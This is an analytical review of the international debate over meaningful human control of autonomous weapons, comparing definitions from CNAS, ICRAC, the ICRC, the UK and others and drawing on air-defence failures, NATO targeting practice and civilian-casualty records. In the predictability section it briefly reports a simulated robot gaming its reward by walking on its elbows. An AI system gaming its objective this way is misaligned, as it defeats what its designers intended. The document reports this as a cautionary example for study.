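Horowitz and Scharre rejected two of ICRAC's standards outright. The first required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. They argued that people have used weapons without a perfect, live view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult. The second required a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. They argued that nobody can call back a thrown rock, and that only modern technology has let commanders redirect or abort some projectiles in flight. Scharre had made much the same argument in July 2014.

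The objection to requiring "full" awareness is convincing. No commander has it, so such a rule would either prohibit nearly everything or not mean what it says. The objection to requiring the ability to abort is weaker, because the comparison with thrown rocks does not account for how long a weapon is in the air. Little can change at the target in the seconds that a rock or a shell is in flight. A Harpy, which searches for radars, may circle for much longer, and in that time an ambulance may arrive or an enemy crew may surrender. The longer a weapon searches, the stronger the case for being able to stop it.

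ICRAC's wording also allows a milder reading than its critics chose, because it refers to suspending the *attack*. An artillery commander can suspend an attack by ordering a battery to cease fire, even though the shells already in flight will land.

ICRAC kept its standards. Its chair, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, repeated them almost word for word as necessary conditions in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a paper written for the CCW in 2018. He supported them with research showing that people under time pressure jump to conclusions, overlook missing evidence and accept what a computer suggests. But he called control with full awareness "the ideal", and he thought that choosing from a computer's list of targets could be acceptable if the operator had time to deliberate. This concedes part of the CNAS objection, since an ideal standard is higher than a minimum one. In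 March 2019 Asaro presented the standards to delegates again, this time for "each and every attack", as general principles from which states could start.

### A missile shot beyond visual range

Horowitz and Scharre's example of a fighter pilot shows how far the three definitions differ. In it, the pilot's radar picks up an aircraft 50 kilometres away, too far to see. The aircraft does not answer an electronic signal that friendly aircraft would answer, and the fighter's computers mark it as hostile. The pilot has a few seconds to decide, and fires. The missile steers itself with its own radar on the last part of its flight.

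The shot may meet Article 36's requirements if the pilot has enough information. The pilot takes a positive action against one target, and both the pilot and the commanders who set the rules of engagement can be held accountable for the result. But the pilot also needs to know why the computers marked this aircraft and what else is flying nearby, which is easier over an empty sea than beside a civilian air route.

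A pilot's attack with a radar-guided missile would fail ICRAC's standards on almost every point except the pilot's mental participation. A radar picture does not give the pilot full awareness, a few seconds is hardly enough time to deliberate, and the pilot may be unable to stop the missile once its own radar has taken over.

The shot meets the CNAS components if the evidence of the target's identity is good enough to judge that the attack is lawful. The pilot decides consciously, has trained with the missile and knows how it will behave. This result was almost inevitable, because Horowitz and Scharre counted such shots as meaningful control from the start and then based their definition on what these shots had in common with their other cases.

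The aircraft might instead have been an airliner with a faulty transponder. If the pilot had done everything feasible to identify it and had good grounds for thinking it hostile, the attack would still meet the CNAS test for human control, even though it killed civilians. The law of armed conflict treats honest and reasonable mistakes similarly, but some advocates of meaningful human control wanted more than the law already provided.

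### Existing law or a new requirement

Horowitz and Scharre separated two readings of "meaningful human control". The narrower reading is that it is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. The legal rules are the same whether a soldier strikes a blow, launches a missile or sends out an autonomous weapon.

On the broader reading, which the primer calls "maximalist", meaningful human control is a requirement in its own right, on a par with distinction and proportionality. A weapon that could satisfy every existing rule would still be illegal if nobody had meaningful control over it. Some supporters of this reading, including Asaro, argued that the requirement had always been implicit in the law, and that nobody had needed to state it while force always involved direct human control.

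The authors chose neither reading and asked only that a definition address their three concerns, but their wording leans towards the narrower one. They wrote that control should focus on helping to ensure that people use weapons in line with international law, and under their information component a person must know enough to act lawfully. The three components offer little support to someone who objects to machines deciding whom to kill, however accurately. Still, the authors insist on a conscious human decision, which the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require.

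### Two shorter texts for delegates

CNAS took the components to Geneva a month later. Its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), delivered on 15 April, added a condition missing from the components in the March paper, that testing take place "in a realistic operating environment". CNAS presented the components as a description of control over present-day weapons "that are not autonomous", and took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether the CCW should adopt it.

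That description does not quite match the research behind it. The March cases included the defensive systems of at least 30 countries, which Horowitz and Scharre classed as autonomous weapons under human supervision. A delegate who heard only the statement could reasonably have thought that the three components of control were based on rifles, bombs and guided missiles alone.

The same month, CNAS published a separate four-page guide for newcomers, *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015). It covered the whole subject, including whether such weapons would be legal, ethical and predictable. Meaningful human control was confined to a single box, which listed the three components and stated that they were the essential ones. The guide left out the open questions from March, including whether meaningful human control was even the right concept. Horowitz and Scharre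 had called the components "merely a starting point" in Just Security's *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*.

The guide's main recommendation was that states examine, perhaps in a working group, how autonomous weapons might affect stability between rivals. Scharre and colleagues cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 on the US stock market, after which exchanges introduced automatic halts in trading, and suggested "human circuit breakers" for weapons. They also noted that automated missile defences could make war less likely by reducing the incentive to attack.

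### Air defence as a disputed baseline

Campaigners also saw value in studying weapons already in service. Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) said that control over these "can inform our orientation to future weapons systems". But the group did not assume that existing control was good enough. Its 2013 paper had cited automatic anti-missile guns on ships as a warning. The British government had not explained which target signals, and which limits on place and time, kept such weapons under meaningful control. Without such an explanation, the group feared a "slippery slope" towards more autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre took the same kind of weapon as evidence that control can take many forms.

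Bode and Watts (2021) examined air defence in much more detail in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Ingvild Bode works at the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts was then at Hertfordshire University. They published the study with the campaign group Drone Wars UK and support a treaty built around meaningful human control. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns or missiles such as Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles.

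For each system, they recorded how upgrades had changed the division of work between crew and machine. Where they could find figures, they also recorded the time from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system could handle at once. They then studied five failures: the US cruiser *Vincennes*'s shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 by a Buk missile over Ukraine in 2014, and Iran's shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

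Several of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target and, if necessary, stop the attack that quickly. They found that operators had moved over the decades from active control to passive supervision. Operators had less to do, but their job was harder and included the sudden takeovers that UNIDIR had warned about in 2016. Bode and Watts think this makes control "meaningless" in some situations.

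They also argue that decades of such use have created an unspoken norm, under which governments accept a reduced human role as appropriate. If they are right, Horowitz and Scharre based their definition on practice in which humans had already lost much of their control.

The evidence on speed fits what psychologists know about supervision, but the catalogue has limits, most of which Bode and Watts acknowledge. Their figures come partly from manufacturers' publicity. The response times measure how fast a machine *can* act, and crews may usually have longer. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, and five failures are not enough to establish how often crews fail.

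Not every failure can be clearly attributed to too much automation, either. The captain of the *Vincennes* authorised the launch himself, and the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. The norm is even harder to establish because Bode and Watts have to infer it from what states do rather than from what they say.

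Horowitz and Scharre explain in their 2015 paper that countries automated these defences because an incoming missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot, and that the crew still decides when to switch the system on and off. Bode and Watts report that in 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, thought Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. Both systems fire at munitions rather than people, in fairly controlled surroundings, and a person can override them.

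This works well for a naval gun that shoots at missiles, but less well for a Patriot or a Buk, which also shoots at aircraft carrying people. In a footnote, the CNAS primer gives the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a real example of the accountability gap, yet its main text counts supervised defensive systems as under meaningful control. Scharre had written a year earlier that incomplete human understanding of how the Patriot worked was a major factor in those deaths. Crews in that position lacked the effective control that the testing and training component requires.

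So the three components can be used to condemn existing practice, if someone checks whether real crews meet them. Horowitz and Scharre did not check this, but Bode and Watts did in a limited way. Bode and Watts's own conditions for meaningful control are fairly similar to the CNAS components. They want operators to understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice and abort. The first two conditions overlap with the CNAS components, so the dispute is more about whether crews have control than about what control is.

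The demand that operators be able to question the machine goes further than the CNAS definition. A study by the engineer Mary Cummings, cited by Sharkey, supports this demand. It examined an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate, even though they were making conscious decisions.

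### What one formula leaves out

Two other members of ICRAC, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, took a different approach. In their 2019 report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they agreed with Horowitz and Scharre that very strict definitions risk banning weapons whose legality nobody has disputed. They gave human control three purposes that nearly match the CNAS concerns: to prevent unlawful harm when a weapon malfunctions, to keep people accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about life and death.

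Critics objected to the search for a single formula for every weapon and use. They did not single out the CNAS components, but the criticism applies to them. In their view, good training and design cannot replace a rule on which decisions people must make at the moment of attack. The three components include no such rule and do not require a person to choose the target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed that a person should normally choose each target, either unaided or from a computer's suggestions, but that states could agree on exceptions. A person would only need to approve the machine's choice if people had already selected the target during planning, or if the weapon operated in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. The power to veto the machine's choice would be enough only for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx. Weapons that loiter, learn or act in swarms would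 call for the stricter default because they are harder to predict.

Under the CNAS definition, a Harpy crew may have meaningful control if it has trained properly and knows enough about the area to judge the attack lawful. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's definition it does not, because the weapon loiters and nobody chooses or approves the radar it hits. They would let a weapon pick targets alone only within limits so tight that the operator has effectively made the choice, as when someone fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

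Amoroso and Tamburrini also wanted designers to make the machine's data intelligible to operators and to have it give reasons for its suggestions. They admitted that the neural networks of 2019 mostly could not meet this standard. The CNAS components include neither feature, although Horowitz and Scharre listed a clear interface among the US directive's requirements.

Their report also includes evidence that some existing practice is restrictive. An early version of the British Brimstone missile always searched for targets by itself, inside an area the operator had set. It did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. Scharre had found similar restraint in the United States, which developed a small loitering munition in the 1990s, never deployed it, and later added a person to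 the loop. A baseline based on such attack weapons would be stricter than one based on missile defence.

A differentiated scheme has its own difficulties, because states would have to agree on every exception and a weapon's purpose can change. Phalanx-type guns would qualify for the lightest form of control as long as they were purely defensive. Bode and Watts quote the Russian arms exporter's description of one such naval gun, the AK-630M-2, which the exporter also offers for use against troops and firing positions on shore.

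## The Red Cross and the "critical functions" of weapons

Horowitz and Scharre studied weapons already in service to work out what human control is. The ICRC wanted to learn from the same weapons, but it first had to settle which weapons the talks were about. In 2014 many people took "autonomous weapon" to mean a future machine that could reason and make its own plans, but the ICRC asked which functions a weapon performs without a person. Even some very simple machines can find and attack a target on their own.

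### Two expert meetings

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in a 2011 report. From 26 to 28 March 2014 it brought 13 independent experts and officials from 21 states to Geneva, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom. The ICRC (2014) published a summary of the meeting on 9 May. Four days later it presented the highlights to the first CCW meeting in a statement titled *Autonomous weapons* (2014).

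For the March meeting, the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can "independently select and attack targets", with autonomy in the "critical functions" of "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". Autonomy in take-off, navigation or route planning does not count. Participants disagreed about the military value of autonomous weapons partly because they used the term differently. Some meant only "fully autonomous" machines that did not exist, while others included missile defences that armed forces had used for years.

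The second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2016 in Versoix, near Geneva, brought together officials from 20 states and 14 experts. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records a shorter definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can "select" and "attack" targets without human intervention. This reduced the four critical functions to two, similar to the "select" and "engage" of the US directive and later UN drafts. But the ICRC explained "select" as including searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, so the wording narrowed more than the content. The new version made it clearer that an autonomous weapon must do both, so a radar that tracks aircraft for a human gunner does not qualify.

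The ICRC based this definition on the role of the human rather than the "degree of autonomy". It argued that a weapon raises the same questions whether a government calls it "highly automated" or "fully autonomous". These questions are whether the weapon can attack lawfully where its users intend to use it, whether anyone would be held responsible for a violation, and whether it is ethical to let the weapon choose targets. The speakers on definitions in 2016 agreed that no clear line separates automated from autonomous weapons. One of them, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, noted that the aerial torpedoes of the First World War had already flown without human guidance after launch.

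### A drone, a gun and a loitering munition

A remotely piloted drone may fly and navigate by itself, but its crew chooses the target and fires. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) calls this "shared control". However advanced its autopilot, the drone is not an autonomous weapon unless its software can launch an attack without the crew. The ICRC warned that some remote-controlled weapons might need only an upgrade to be able to do this.

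The C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx gun, defends military bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, although its software follows fairly simple rules. A radar detects an incoming shell, a computer estimates its path, and the gun fires if the speed and path fall within set limits. A speaker at the ICRC meeting in 2016 explained that the commander decides when to switch it on, supervises it and can switch it off. The computer receives constant updates on the routes of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where the gun may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves.

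The speaker said there had been no reports of civilian harm in 11 years. The absence of reports is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an independent investigation would be. When participants asked whether the gun's speed left time for anyone to intervene, they were told that it operated only for limited periods. This reduces how often a mistake can happen but does not help an operator stop one.

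The Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts for radars, is also an autonomous weapon, with much more freedom in space and time than the gun. The related Harop is harder to classify because it can either select targets itself or attack under remote control. Read literally, a definition based on what a weapon "can" do covers the Harop in both modes. In practice, the ICRC seems to have classified weapons by how armed forces used them. It wrote in 2019 that no autonomous weapon in use attacked people without human authorisation, even though manufacturers had offered border "sentry" guns with an autonomous mode. Classifying weapons by use would make compliance with a treaty hard to check, since an inspector cannot tell from the outside which mode a crew will use.

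### Definitions that cover only future machines

British officials defined autonomy very differently at the 2014 meeting. They called a weapon automated if it follows preset rules with predictable outcomes. An autonomous weapon would be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and would choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The French definition that UNIDIR examined was about as strict, requiring that the weapon have no link to the chain of command. Neither definition covers the drone, the C-RAM or the Harpy.

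| Weapon | ICRC, 2016 | US directive, 2012 | UK and France at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| C-RAM gun | Autonomous | Autonomous, under supervision | Not autonomous |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Missile that finds a tank in a chosen area | Autonomous, within narrow limits | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
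| Sea mine that fires a torpedo | Autonomous | Outside the directive, which excludes mines | Not autonomous |

The United Kingdom promised in 2014 that it would not permit the "autonomous release of weapons" and that its weapons would always be under human control. The first promise required no change, because no existing weapon was autonomous under the UK's own definition. British officials said that human control of the automated weapons the country did have could mean setting the parameters in advance, which a Harpy crew also does.

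Two academics later criticised this definition in evidence to a House of Lords committee. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, wrote that it presumably explained how the defence ministry could say it had no lethal autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, objected that it set a very high, possibly unattainable technical bar and differed from many other states' definitions.

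A narrow definition helps negotiators because governments could ban the machines that worry people most without giving up the guns that protect their ships. But a weapon can kill the wrong person without understanding anything. A robotics expert at the 2016 meeting said it was a misconception that machines would need human-like artificial intelligence to take decisions.

The ICRC cited a 2017 SIPRI survey that found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition, and another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator. Rules based on the ICRC's definition would have to cover all 49, probably by permitting some uses and restricting others. A ban based on the British or French definition could be total, but it would affect none of the 49.

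Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed signs of flexibility in a new British defence ministry paper and credited pressure from campaigners and parliament. A Lords committee report on AI had just examined the British wording and, according to Army Technology, found that definitions varied significantly between countries. The government eventually dropped the phrase about higher-level intent. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* quotes the new test, under which a system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" is unacceptable.

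This is closer to the ICRC's approach because it starts from functions and the human role, but the government did not replace the old definition. The Lords committee on AI in weapons urged it to adopt a definition, as UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* reports. Lord Minto, a minister, replied that the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life cycle, according to Computer Weekly.

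### The objection that the definition is too broad

Some participants in 2016 objected that the ICRC's definition included weapons that states already regarded as legal. One said that states would not agree to any regulation without a narrower definition. Governments are unlikely to start negotiations that seem to put their ships' defences at risk. The dispute also took up time. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) notes that, years later, some CCW parties still saw a shared definition as a precondition for progress.

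Mines strengthen the objection. The Mk 60 CAPTOR, a US sea mine no longer in service, was tethered to the seabed, recognised submarines by their sound and launched a torpedo at them. Even an ordinary landmine goes off without anyone choosing the victim, and the Pentagon's law of war manual says mines may be regarded as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". A category that includes both a landmine and a swarm of learning drones may seem too broad to be useful.

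The ICRC replied that the breadth was deliberate. It was using the definition to decide what to study and was not proposing to ban everything within it. Its *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), written for the CCW meeting that April, argued that existing weapons show what makes autonomy acceptable. Missile defences have a single task, fire mainly at objects, operate in a limited area for a limited time, and can be switched off. Because of these limits, their users can roughly predict what will happen. A weapon that moves over a wide area, carries out several tasks or adapts its own behaviour could lose that predictability.

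This is a good reply to the charge that the category is useless, because anyone who excludes existing weapons at the outset cannot learn from them. Mines are instructive because their users had so little control over whom they killed. It is a weaker reply to the political objection, since governments had no guarantee that their weapons would be permitted. The ICRC eventually addressed that objection in its 2021 position, which kept a broad definition but asked for a ban on only some of the weapons it covers.

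Existing weapons are also an imperfect model, as Bode and Watts later argued about air defence. One speaker in 2016 cited a period in which the Patriot missile system apparently attacked friendly aircraft in two of 13 engagements.

The meeting also left open what counts as an attack, the question that had complicated Article 36's wording. Participants could not settle whether an attack happens when a commander activates the weapon or only when the weapon uses force. It therefore remained unclear when the commander must judge proportionality.

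### Intent and the specific attack

In August 2017 the ICRC held a round table on ethics with philosophers, roboticists and other experts. It submitted the resulting paper, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), to the expert group's meeting in April 2018, as Arms Control Today's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) notes. The ICRC put less weight on objections based on technical shortcomings, because better technology could remove them. It concentrated on whether people still make the decision to use force, whether they remain morally responsible for it, and whether killing by machine violates the victim's dignity.

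The central argument is that the user of an autonomous weapon intends it to attack a kind of target but does not form an intention about each attack. Someone firing an ordinary guided weapon picks a specific armoured vehicle at a specific place and time, while someone activating an autonomous weapon gives it a description of armoured vehicles, an area measured in square kilometres and a period of minutes or hours. A soldier can also decide to spare a lawful target, whereas an autonomous weapon fires when the data match the description.

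The ICRC used this to derive an ethical standard for human control, which requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack. The standard allows some autonomy. A weapon that flies for ten minutes leaves much less to chance than one that loiters for two days. The ICRC thought the standard might rule out weapons that target people, and might also limit those that target objects, depending on the danger to people in or near them.

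Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that results matter more than process, and that a precise machine might kill fewer civilians. The ICRC said such claims are contentious without supporting evidence and depend heavily on context. This response was reasonable in 2018, but it does not answer the argument in principle, since evidence could appear later.

Ordinary weapons also do not always fit the ICRC's contrast. An artillery crew shelling a trench knows where and when the shells will land but not who is in the trench, so the difference is one of degree. The ICRC acknowledged that it remained unclear how close the connection must be, and it addressed the practical side of that question in a joint report with SIPRI (2020).

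### Predictability, supervision and time

The technical paper of August 2019 grew out of a round table on 7 and 8 June 2018 with specialists in robotics and AI. The ICRC (2019) also filed a version as an official expert-group document. The paper covered civilian machines such as autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars, for which engineers already had safety standards or were writing them.

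The ICRC separated reliability, which is how consistently a system works without failing, from predictability. It then distinguished two kinds of predictability, much as UNIDIR had separated predictable actions from predictable results. Narrow predictability means that users know how the system works, while broad predictability means that they know what will result from using it. A landmine can be reliable and predictable in the narrow sense, because it explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC made the same point about loitering weapons that attack radars, such as the Harpy.

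Machine learning can remove the narrow kind of predictability as well. In one simulation, researchers rewarded a six-legged robot for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows. Developers cannot easily find such surprises in advance, because they cannot test every situation a machine may face. In war, an enemy will also try to deceive it.

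The ICRC's remarks on image recognition describe the technology of 2019, and software has improved a great deal since. Its point about broad predictability is less dated, because even with excellent software a commander cannot know in advance what will enter the search area. Better software could still reduce the danger if it reliably detected civilians and held fire. The ICRC doubted that users could keep autonomous weapons within the law except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments, and that conclusion therefore depends partly on how well the machines perform.

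The ICRC concluded that operators supervising a weapon need to know what is happening and have enough time and a working means to intervene. Even then, the problems that UNIDIR had described in 2016 remain, such as operators trusting the machine too much or having to take control suddenly. Operators may also feel that the machine is morally responsible. The ICRC called supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements", but "no panacea".

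It suggested that designers might build in an alert before every attack, early enough for the operator to authorise or stop it. This would suit a loitering munition with a radio link, which can usually circle a little longer, but not the C-RAM, which has only seconds to hit an incoming shell. States would have to exempt such guns and rely on the limits that people set before switching them on.

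## Studies of how militaries select and approve targets

The ICRC's proposed alert before every attack assumes the operator decides whether to attack. In a planned air strike, intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders have usually made most of that decision before the operator is involved. Several researchers therefore looked for human control in the organisation that plans an attack and the procedures it follows.

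In *NATO's Targeting Process*, in print by October 2015, Roorda (2015) argued that armed forces could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed targeting steps like NATO's and if people still decided when and how to use each weapon. One of the people he thanked for comments was Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch lawyer who later developed the argument most fully. In slides dated 13 April, the week of the third informal CCW meeting, Ekelhof (2016) already treated the targeting process as a place where people exercise control.

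Ekelhof's main account of targeting is *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), an article in the US Naval War College's journal. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research. She attended targeting courses, exercises and wargames, and talked to more than 50 practitioners, including planners, weapons specialists and legal advisers. Few civilians get such access. But the Dutch defence ministry cleared the material for publication and the interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check what they told her.

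### The six phases of NATO's targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps in which armed forces set objectives, choose and approve targets, strike them and assess the result. In NATO, the member states' council must first decide to intervene, and it also approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, then works through six phases with a large staff. The phases overlap, and the staff often return to an earlier one.

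| Phase | What people do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander turns political aims into military tasks | Tasks, with limits on civilian harm |
| 2. Target development | Staff study, check and rank possible targets | A prioritised list that the commander has approved |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | A recommended weapon and precautions |
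| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander gives final approval and assigns each target to a force | Instructions to a unit |
| 5. Planning and execution | The unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out | The attack |
| 6. Assessment | Staff examine the attack's effects and lawfulness | Corrections for the next round |

Ekelhof paid most attention to target development. Analysts first study how an enemy system works as a whole, which can take months. Hitting the wrong point in an oil refinery, for example, may start a fire that endangers the population and ruins a plant the country will need after the war. Other staff then check that the intelligence is correct and that the target still serves the purpose they think it does. They also ask whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and what would happen if they left the target alone. Finally, a board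 that includes legal advisers and national representatives discusses the target, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it.

The ICRC counts "selecting" a target as a critical function. Ekelhof pointed out that much of this happens in phase 2, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use. She wanted the debate to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting, which would include software that doesn't fire a weapon. One Pentagon specialist told her that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. These staff had far more drone video than they could watch, and the United States had started Project Maven to have software identify and label what the cameras recorded.

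Software used in targeting can determine which images an analyst sees and whether someone is labelled hostile. A person may still approve every strike, but do so using information the software has already selected and labelled. Ekelhof thought this could influence the choice of targets as much as autonomy in the weapon itself. The usual definitions of autonomous weapons exclude such software.

### A bomb dropped through cloud

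Ekelhof's clearest example comes from an August 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

Before the pilot boards the aircraft, others have identified the compound as a military target and confirmed that an attack would be lawful. They have estimated that the risk to civilians is low if the pilot follows the prescribed precautions, and they have chosen the type and number of bombs and the exact aim point. The pilot receives all this in a target package, along with a weather forecast.

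In the air, the pilot follows a shorter cycle that air forces call "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". To *find* the compound, the pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach it. *Fix* normally means confirming the target with sensors, but in this weather the pilot relies on the approval given at headquarters. The compound does not move, so there is little to *track*. The *target* step covers the law and the risk to civilians, which headquarters has already considered, and the pilot may have permission to strike without asking again. To *engage*, the pilot presses a switch at the moment the aircraft's computer suggests, and the bomb guides itself down. The pilot may be unable to *assess* much more than whether the bomb hit, so others must gather more evidence later.

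The pilot never collects intelligence on the compound or analyses the law. This is uncomfortably close to Asaro's example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof saw arguments both for and against calling it meaningful human control, since the pilot follows a computer's prompt but also expects a particular effect on a known target. She thought it more useful to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. She called this "distributed control", meaning control spread over many people and sometimes machines. She presented the argument to policy readers in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019).

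The example counts against any standard that requires the last person in the chain to deliberate about the target, because a routine strike with an ordinary guided bomb would fail to meet it. But this is an easy case, since the target is fixed, the risk to civilians is low, and the staff had time to prepare. When a target appears too late for the full process, the pilot may get only a minimal briefing and may not know what type of target it is.

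This may happen often in a large war. NATO states ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya and against Islamic State. Ekelhof also excluded self-defence systems such as Phalanx from her analysis because they fire without an elaborate targeting process beforehand. Her model therefore applies least to the autonomous weapons that armed forces use most widely.

### Evidence from civilian deaths and friendly fire

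Larry Lewis spent years analysing civilian casualties and friendly fire at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and other government clients. His report *Redefining Human Control*, which CNA (2018) published in March, used the record of recent wars to dispute the belief that civilians are safe if a person makes the final decision to fire.

Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In May 2011, soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province mistook girls cutting grass with sickles on a nearby ridge for men. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week. The girls appeared to be digging and moving rocks, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over her back. They wore no headscarves because they were using them to carry the grass. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and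 wounded four.

Trained troops also fired on their own side in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties. One of the 19 was a Navy pilot. A Patriot battery had misclassified the pilot's aircraft as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode, and the system fired a few seconds later.

A narrow view of this shootdown would look only at the operator's order and the automatic launch. Lewis identified several earlier points at which people could have prevented it:

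- Planners had put Patriot batteries in the area without setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- An early-warning aircraft had identified the jets as friendly, but nobody matched its information with the battery's.
- Training had not emphasised checking other sources.
- The battery did not consult a higher headquarters that might have known more.

Lewis also had evidence that making decisions earlier can save lives. After an incident in May 2009 that killed at least 26 Afghan civilians by the US count, the international force changed how it planned operations. Its staff used surveillance to learn the normal pattern of daily life in an area, and commanders placed snipers in advance so that they would need less artillery and bombing. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or the troops' safety. Lewis attributed much of this to soldiers having fewer decisions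 to make under pressure. That is plausible, but the force changed its guidance, training and tactics at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

During the period Lewis had studied in Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, even though their good cameras, precise weapons and time to watch seemed to offer a similar benefit. He blamed a complicated command structure and poor information sharing.

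In Uruzgan province in February 2010, for example, analysts watching a drone's video told its crew that children were with a group of vehicles. The troops on the ground, who had to decide on the attack, never learned of this. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The attack ended when the pilots noticed people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear.

Lewis used the case to illustrate human error, but it also counts against relying too heavily on a distributed process. Someone in the chain knew the crucial fact, but it never reached the people who needed it. The helicopter pilots, at the end of the chain, were the ones who saw enough to stop.

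He recommended that the CCW concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks, with human control as one means of doing so. States could introduce autonomous weapons first where there are few civilians, such as under water, and compare their rate of mistaken attacks with that of other weapons. If the rate proved lower, using them might count as a legally required precaution. He also wanted more software in the planning stages. A CNA news release described a 2017 strike on a bridge over the Euphrates that caused no civilian casualties but cut a pipeline supplying water to Raqqa, a consequence that planners might have foreseen with better analysis.

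Comparing machines' errors with people's is difficult, partly because nobody can know a weapon's error rate in war until armed forces have used it there. Some writers reject the comparison altogether. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if the machines follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do.

Lewis and Ekelhof did not reach their conclusions independently, since he cited her article before it came out and she cited earlier CNA research on drones. But they used different evidence. Ekelhof's shows how a staff is supposed to work and how its members describe that work, while Lewis's shows what happened when the work went wrong.

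### Control by design and control in use

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) was a group of engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), the German foreign ministry funded the panel to assist the Geneva debate. The panel distinguished control by design, which engineers build into a weapon, from control in use, which people exercise during an operation. This distinction is central to iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control*, published in August 2019, but the academics of ICRAC had already welcomed the distinction in a statement to delegates that March.

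In the German policy paper *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (2021), Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs, three members of the panel's staff, explain that human control requires at least one person to understand the situation and be able to intervene. The weapon's designers must make both possible, and its users must be able to do both during the actual operation. Even an attentive operator with a clear display can do little if there is no time to read it or if the weapon cannot receive an order to stop.

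In a 2019 statement to the expert group, iPRAW compared two weapons that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One only shoots down incoming munitions, while the other also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision could be enough for the first. Before the second fires back, someone has to understand what is at the source, which might be a launcher in a field or one beside a school, and make a legal judgement. Because the same technical function can need different kinds of control, iPRAW saw little point in arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins.

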